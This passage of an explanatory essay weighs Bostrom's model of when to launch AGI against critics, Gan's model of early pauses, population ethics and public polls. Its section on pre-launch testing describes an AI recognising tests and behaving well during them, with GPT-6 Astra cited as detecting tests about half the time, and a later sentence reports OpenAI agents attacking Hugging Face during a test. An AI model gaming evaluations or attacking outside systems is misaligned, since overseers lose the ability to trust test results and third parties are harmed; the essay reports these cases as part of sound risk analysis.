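| Basic formula | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | about 1 year | about 8.4 years |

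None of these changes lengthens the optimal delay from months to decades, which supports Bostrom's claim that the pattern is robust. But they all keep the model's structure, in which the danger comes entirely from the launch and safety improves at a steady pace that doesn't depend on what anyone is building.

### Fast at first, then a pause

In a more detailed version, Bostrom lets the pace of safety progress vary and divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, and safety researchers have to work with weaker systems. The second begins when a developer has a system it could launch. Researchers can then study that system directly and use it in their work, so he expects a burst of progress that slows as they solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 5% or 10% a year in the first phase. In the second, it falls at a rate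 of 70% a year for weeks or months, then 25% for about a year, then 5% or 10% for several years, and 2% after that.

At each moment, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*). This threshold is 2% while the risk is falling by 70% a year. It rises to 8% when progress slows to 25% a year, 32% at 5% a year and 54% at 2% a year. So the faster researchers are reducing the risk, the lower it has to be before launching is worthwhile.

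Suppose the burst lasts three months and the next stage a year. A system that starts at 10% drops to 7.4% after three months, which is below the new threshold, so its developer should launch then. A system that starts at 20% falls to 15% after three months and to 11% a year later. Its developer should launch after 15 months, when progress slows again. The same is true for a system that starts at 50%, which has fallen to 28% by then.

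Bostrom then also lets people choose how fast to go through the first phase, before the system exists. In many of his scenarios they should speed it up, because the best safety work can start only once the system exists and because fewer people die in the meantime. In one scenario where AGI would otherwise be five years away, the best launch date can be only 1.3 years from now. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

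The advice assumes that hurrying is harmless in itself. In the model, speeding up the first phase gives up some slow safety progress but doesn't make the resulting system more dangerous. A developer that rushed might choose a design that is powerful but hard to understand, and the burst of progress might then be smaller.

The advice also relies on the pause happening. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and the pauses in the examples above last up to 15. Government action could make a pause longer. However, an exemption for national security might move the work into military projects with less oversight, and an international ban might push it into secret programmes or the least cooperative countries. He suggests that the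 United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. Without something like that, developers could follow the first half of the advice without pausing.

Bostrom says his results don't support any particular policy. He also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, including the sudden rebound and the permanent ban discussed earlier.

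### Testing before the launch

A developer won't know how dangerous its system is. In the last version of the model, the probability of catastrophe when AGI first becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example, fails the test 30% of the time.

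Before the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The developer therefore learns a good deal from one test about whether the system is terrible, but even several passes wouldn't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

The best plan is then to choose the launch date based on test results rather than fix it in advance. The developer launches early if its system keeps passing tests and continues working on the system if it keeps failing. On average the developer still pauses briefly, and it typically launches within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous.

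The tests in the model are noisy but unbiased, because the chance of failing always equals the true risk. A system that recognized a test and behaved well during it would pass far too often, and its developer would launch too early. This has become a practical problem, since GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Bostrom adds that tests are worthless unless the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

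### A death rate three times too high

The weakest number in the formula may be *m₀*, the yearly chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% because people have about 40 years left on average, which is what a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death would give. But about 61 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.76%, which is less than a third of Bostrom's figure.

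The discrepancy arises because real death rates rise steeply with age. Most people have little chance of dying in the next ten years and a large chance of dying several decades from now. Assuming a constant death rate spreads their deaths evenly over time, which greatly overstates how many would die in the first few years of a wait. This exaggerates the loss from launching in ten years instead of now, but it doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on the 40-year average.

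Bostrom tests other death rates, but only from the moment AGI becomes available. When he lowers the rate to 1 in 1,400, as if a cure for ageing had arrived, the best pauses get longer, though not dramatically if people discount the future at 3% a year. He also tries doubling the original rate to 1 in 20. He doesn't try today's rate. Online commenters mostly criticised the paper's ethics rather than this omission.

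The following recalculation is therefore not from his paper. Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% in the formula, with risk falling by 10% a year, lowers the threshold for launching from 18.6% to 6.1%. If the risk starts at 5%, people should still launch at once. If it starts at 20%, they should wait about 11 years instead of eight months.

Eleven years is too long, because people's death rate rises as they grow older while waiting. A better approximation starts that rate at 0.76% and raises it by about 3.7% a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years.

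| Yearly chance of dying before launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.76%, constant | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.76%, rising with age | about 8 years | about 15 years |

This is a bigger change than any from discounting or risk aversion. It weakens the claim that the best delays tend to be short, at least when safety improves steadily and people value distant years as much as near ones.

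The correction matters less under Bostrom's other assumptions. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, accounting for the rising death rate lengthens the wait from zero to about two years in the 20% case, and from 6.7 years to about ten in the 50% case. Discounting the future at 3% is a reason to launch sooner whatever the death rate.

A burst of safety progress changes the best launch time for some developers but not others. With a death rate of 0.76%, the developer whose system starts at a 20% risk should still launch after 15 months, because progress then becomes too slow to justify waiting longer. The developer that starts at 5% should now wait 15 months instead of three, and the one that starts at 50% should wait several years instead of 15 months. Bostrom's case for short pauses therefore holds for moderate risks if he is right that most of the safety progress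 arrives early in the second phase. If progress is slow and steady, the best pause under his own formula is much longer than he suggests.

A single average death rate also can't give the right launch date for everyone, because a 90-year-old's yearly chance of dying is far above 2.5% and a child's is far below it.

### Are earlier months of delay worth more?

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is near the end, but a newer model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts it near the beginning. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies the months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. He takes his numbers from the AI Futures Project. In its worked example, the project expects this period to last 18 months at full speed and to carry a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose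 control.

In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Operating an AI of a given capability adds risk every month, and training a more capable one adds risk with each increase in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Gan calculates from the project's figures that a month of safety research at the usual scale reduces every later risk by 8.3%.

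A month's pause then has a simple value:

**share of later risk that the month's research removes × risk still to come − risk of operating the current model for another month**

A pause is very valuable at the start of development, when nearly all of the risk lies ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. A one-month pause at that point lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Pausing becomes less valuable as development goes on, because less risk remains for new knowledge to reduce and the model in use becomes more dangerous to keep running. After about month 16, a pause with the usual scale of safety research does more harm than good. If the company pauses for a year at the start and moves the freed computing power into safety research, the probability falls from 75% to 15%.

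Gan leaves out the people who die of ordinary causes during the pause, but this makes little difference. About 5 million people die in a month. If losing control meant that everyone died, lowering the probability of catastrophe by three percentage points would save about 240 million lives on average. Even if the probability at full speed were only 5%, the same calculation would give about 30 million lives.

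The number of lives depends on the assumed 8.3%, which amounts to a fall of about 64% a year, far faster than the 10% in the worked examples above. At that rate, waiting is also optimal under Bostrom's formula, for about nine months if the risk starts at 5%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan describes his numbers as judgments, not estimates.

The two models differ on timing because they rest on different assumptions about when the danger arises. Bostrom assumes that a finished system is harmless until its launch, so a pause just before the launch can still reduce the whole risk. Gan assumes that a company can lose control at any point, so a late pause can't undo risks that people have already run. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which favours Gan's assumption.

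The other difference is what safety researchers can learn from weaker models. Gan's main scenario assumes that research is as productive early as late, and that everything learned on an early model still works on a stronger one. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of the knowledge becomes useless along the way, the best time to start pausing moves only to the third month, with almost no gain. When both are true, it moves to the tenth month, and a year's pause leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe instead of 30%. So even assumptions close to Bostrom's make a late pause only slightly better than an early one in this model.

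In both models, delay is justified only if someone uses the time well. Gan considers a case in which safety research produces nothing and a company shifts computing power away from making its AI more capable, stretching the 18 months to 30. In Gan's calculation, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

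## Whose lives are counted, and who would choose to wait

Bostrom's formula for the best launch date adds up the years that people alive today can expect to live, so it leaves out a child born next year. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view counts the welfare of everyone who might ever live, including people who will never be born if a catastrophe comes first. Switching from one view to the other can reverse the conclusion about delay, even if every number in Bostrom's formula stays the same.

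### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* examines what humanity gives up when technology comes late. A civilization that spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could use the energy of about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that running a human mind takes at most 10¹⁷ operations a second. Together, the stars could then power 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

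He added a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences. He assumed ten billion biological people around each star, which gives a loss of about 10¹⁴ lives a second. Both per-second figures are rounded up by a factor of about three. For comparison, roughly two people die each second today.

Bostrom advised people who count all possible lives to maximize the chance that humanity ever reaches the stars and to worry much less about when, even though this sounds like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that making an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely is worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, 1% of that is ten million.

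### Does faster progress also bring the end closer?

Even the small loss from a delay may not be real. Toby Ord argued in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that whether there is any loss depends on how humanity ends.

If everything humanity will ever achieve comes a year late, the effect depends on what eventually ends humanity. If something outside our control, such as the brightening of the Sun, fixes the date of the end, the delay removes one year at the highest level humanity would have reached, which could be a very good year for a very large number of people. If some later invention destroys us instead, the delay postpones the end by a year as well. Humanity then gets all the same good years plus one more at today's level, so the delay is a slight gain.

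Ord thinks we know too little about which of these is true to say whether advancing all progress is good. He suggests trying to change which kinds of progress come first. Slowing frontier AI alone would be an attempt to do that, and the case for it would have to rest on the dangers it reduced.

### Two answers from the same philosopher

Twenty-three years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom recommends a launch within months for many starting risks, including some that are too high by the earlier paper's reasoning. The recommendations differ because the two papers count different people. The table shows how much a year's delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to be worthwhile on each view.

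| Who counts | What a year's delay loses | Cut in risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, if AI would end nearly all deaths | up to 62 million lives | about 0.75 points |
| Everyone who might ever live, if humanity would last a billion years | one year in a billion | 0.0000001 points |
| The same, allowing for the other dangers that Ord estimated | a 0.035% chance of losing everything | 0.035 points |

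The third row is the fairer test of the impersonal view, because humanity could be wiped out by a virus or a war while it waits. The required cut there is still only about one-twentieth of that in the first row.

Bostrom has not withdrawn the older argument. In a footnote to the new paper, he writes that his 2003 paper showed how very long delays can be best from the impersonal standpoint if they lower existential risk. He explains in a preface to the online version that he had also planned an impersonal analysis, but set it aside to keep the text from growing too long, and that it "might never get done". He told online commenters that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, like a party with some seats in a parliament.

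The earlier work was also compatible with the later conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* said that people who count only existing lives should accept only a modified version of its advice. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) discussed reasons both to speed up and to slow down AI development, and argued that designers must give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations before it becomes too powerful to stop.

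Bostrom's calculations have since reached people who may never see these qualifications. In November 2026 he appeared on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that he described a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years as "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound". The article notes that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live so long. It also notes that the analysis is mainly about people who are already alive, but the headline leaves this out.

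### Critics of counting only the living

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to living people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out where one ethical view leads. Häggström thinks a scholar is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish now and which to leave for a future that may never come.

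The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle, abstract and conclusions, and he denies that his results support any particular policy. But he sometimes leaves the restriction out. For example, he says that surgery is the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without adding that this holds for people who count only the living. People often drop such restrictions when they repeat a result, and Bostrom agreed with a commenter that this was likely to happen to his.

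Another commenter objected by comparing two launches, building on Bostrom's remark that the risk could equally represent the share of people killed. The first launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years. Each person alive today has the same prospects in both, so they have the same value in the simple model.

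If future generations count even a little, the first launch is worse than the second, because the second leaves 240 million survivors who can have children, while the first will probably leave nobody. Almost everyone would call the second an atrocity, so the commenter concluded that anyone who rejects it should also reject the first. The objection doesn't depend on the extreme figure of 97%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's basic formula recommends launching when the risk is still about 32%.

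Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy, which doesn't make the risk acceptable. He also saw a difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were the same on paper. The lottery would give some people far longer lives than others, which troubles people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

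His first answer is right. The second is weaker, because people who launch a superintelligence that kills everyone have done more than allow those deaths. The point about equality favours the first launch only because that launch would most likely make everyone equal by killing them all.

Another objection is that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does and staked everything on a slim chance of living for centuries, we might not be here. If ten generations in a row had each run an 18.6% risk of extinction, the level at which launching is optimal under his basic formula, humanity would have had about a one in eight chance of surviving. The comparison isn't exact, since one success would have removed the need for the next gamble. But it shows how much risk a generation can impose on later ones when it counts only its own lives.

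### In defence of counting the living

One commenter defended Bostrom's approach by arguing that if 10²³ possible people each have significant moral weight, the billions who exist count for almost nothing. In his opinion, no moral view with that result deserves to be taken seriously, and he said he would think so even if he believed the risks from AI were higher.

Bostrom's own earlier work illustrates the worry. In 2013 he wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Taken literally, this would allow a government to let 62 million people die for a change in risk that nobody could measure. Häggström, who now objects that Bostrom leaves future people out, wrote a decade ago that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians used the 2013 claim as a guide to policy.

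The same commenter said that most people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, noting that birth rates are falling, people save too little even for their own old age, and they keep putting cheap fuel ahead of the climate. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries. They also argued that nearly all politicians would call it a disaster if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, although on a strict person-affecting view this would harm only the people who wanted children or mind being the last.

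If humanity has a long future, even a little concern for future people can make delay worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay leads to 62 million more deaths and, after allowing for other dangers, makes extinction 0.1 percentage points less likely. Counting only people alive today, the delay does more harm than good, since the lower risk saves only 8 million of them on average. Bostrom's 2013 claim implies about 10¹⁶ future people. With that many, the delay is worthwhile if each of them counts for at least 1/185,000 as much as a living person.

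But if some other disaster would end humanity within a thousand years anyway, only about 130 billion more people would be born. Each would then have to count for about two fifths as much as a living person. So the length of the future, which nobody knows, matters as much here as the ethics.

### The old and the young

Living people would also disagree about waiting if each considered only their own survival. Bostrom's basic formula, applied to one person at a time, gives the highest risk at which that person should prefer an immediate launch to a further wait. The table is based on rounded death rates for a rich country and the assumption that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

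| Person | Chance of dying this year | Prefers to launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0% (always wait) |
| 50-year-old | 0.5% | 4% |
| 70-year-old | 2% | 15% |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 32% |
| 90-year-old | 15% | about 60% |
| Patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | more than 80% |

If people cared only about their own lifespans, a 90-year-old should want to launch AI today even at a 20% risk of catastrophe, while her grandson should want to wait for decades. The world's median age is a little over 30, and a person of that age has perhaps a 0.2% chance of dying within a year. If everyone voted out of self-interest, the middle voter would wait until the risk fell to about 1%.

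Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they would lose less if it failed and gain more if it succeeded. He thinks these conflicts might prolong a delay. The people who decide are rarely very old or very sick, so they may keep choosing to wait, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same preference will have replaced them.

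If the risk starts at 20%, for example, the earlier estimate that allows for ageing puts the best launch date for people alive today about eight years away. But more than a billion children will be born in that time, and they keep the average death rate low. So a government that always counted whoever was alive at the time would wait about 11 years.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for the odds to improve.

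Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, which might suggest that they would do better to wait. The gap in life expectancy between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years at birth, and it shrinks but doesn't close when measured in average remaining years.

This argument depends on the poor receiving treatments at the same time as everyone else, which hasn't happened with malaria or tuberculosis. If a cure for ageing took twenty years longer to reach Malawi than Switzerland, Malawians would face the same risk as the Swiss when the AI was launched but benefit much less.

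It is also unclear whether age itself makes someone badly off. The old are worse off if we count the years a person has left, but the young are worse off if we count the years already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the better claim just for having lived less so far. He prefers to compare whole lifespans, which are equal here.

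Measured by lifespan, the worst off in rich countries are people of about 80. Those much older have already outlived the average, and the young can expect decades of medical progress. So this comparison also favours developing AI quickly, at least in rich countries. In poor countries, where many children die young, Bostrom says the answer isn't obvious without detailed calculation.

### Is seventy years enough?

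Many people feel that dying at 25 is a tragedy in a way that dying at 85 is not. Bostrom calls one version of this the "full cup" view, in which it is bad to die before about 70 but years beyond that add little. This view moves the best launch date much later, because centuries of additional life lose most of their value, while the young could still lose the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had.

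Bostrom thinks the feeling comes from what old age is like now, with its illness, loneliness and dependence, and would fade if 90-year-olds were healthy and their friends were alive. He cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds were willing to give up a month at most. Relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

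The study is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 is worth little to the people living it, but it provides much less evidence about whether a person's fifth century would be worth as much as her first.

Bostrom's reply doesn't refute another version of the idea, based on what the philosopher John Harris described as a "fair innings", a normal lifespan that everyone should have a chance to reach. Someone can agree that an 85-year-old values her life as much as anyone and still think that a ten-year-old should come first, because the child hasn't had those years yet. On that view, it would be unfair to risk the child's ordinary life to extend his grandmother's. The view doesn't forbid a launch, since children with fatal diseases also miss their innings, but far more children would lose theirs in a failed launch than to disease during a few years of waiting.

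### Grandchildren and consent

Bostrom acknowledges that old people might accept a delay in launching AI for the sake of their grandchildren, but says that young people might also accept more risk for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

This symmetry is doubtful. Many grandparents would give up their last years to protect a grandchild, but few would want the grandchild to risk sixty years for them. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out the great-grandchildren people hope to have. He conceded to a commenter that accounting for people's ordinary wish that the world not end would require the separate analysis he has put off.

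Häggström's main objection is that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would go too far, because it would amount to a ban, but he considers agreement from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum before anyone builds superintelligence. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient can use an analysis of the odds even though the decision about surgery is hers, and that whatever process decides about AI is unlikely to be very legitimate anyway.

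That is a forecast, and it doesn't make consent less important. Supporters of faster AI development can answer Häggström that patients who die during a pause never agreed to it. This objection has some force, especially if healthy people outvote the dying. But dying patients already have their diseases, while the launch would expose people to a new danger. A majority vote would respect more people's wishes than a decision by one company, though children and future generations would have no say in either.

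### What people say they want

In June 2026 Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, published an essay in *The Atlantic* saying she would prefer AI to advance more slowly, although a cure for cancer could benefit her personally. Her position shows that patients may not want what is in their interests by Bostrom's calculation.

Bostrom expects such differences. People may disagree with his assumptions about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterward. They may care about relatives or later generations, misjudge their own interests, or say what they think others approve of. Any of these could explain why a particular patient prefers to wait, and only some would be mistakes. A single essay also can't represent patients in general, and others with the same diagnosis might reasonably want the cure as soon as possible.

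Polls suggest that most Americans would rather go slowly:

- In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.
- The Axios Harris Poll of May 2025 offered a choice between companies that develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later, and companies that move fast and make mistakes. Slowness won by 77% to 23%.
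- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. About 5% wanted it as fast as possible.

The wording of these questions makes caution attractive. It is hard to oppose "getting it right the first time," and data security has nothing to do with extinction. The Harris question mentions later breakthroughs, but none of the three includes a figure for the risk or the possibility that some patients might die while they wait. The answers are good evidence that the public distrusts haste, but they reveal little about how it would weigh cures against the risk of catastrophe.

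Häggström guesses that if people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. But most people accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits, such as when they drive to work, so the risk they would actually accept is probably above zero.

People's concern for future generations also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% dying to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying. The share was about three quarters when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have a very long future,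 better than today in every way.
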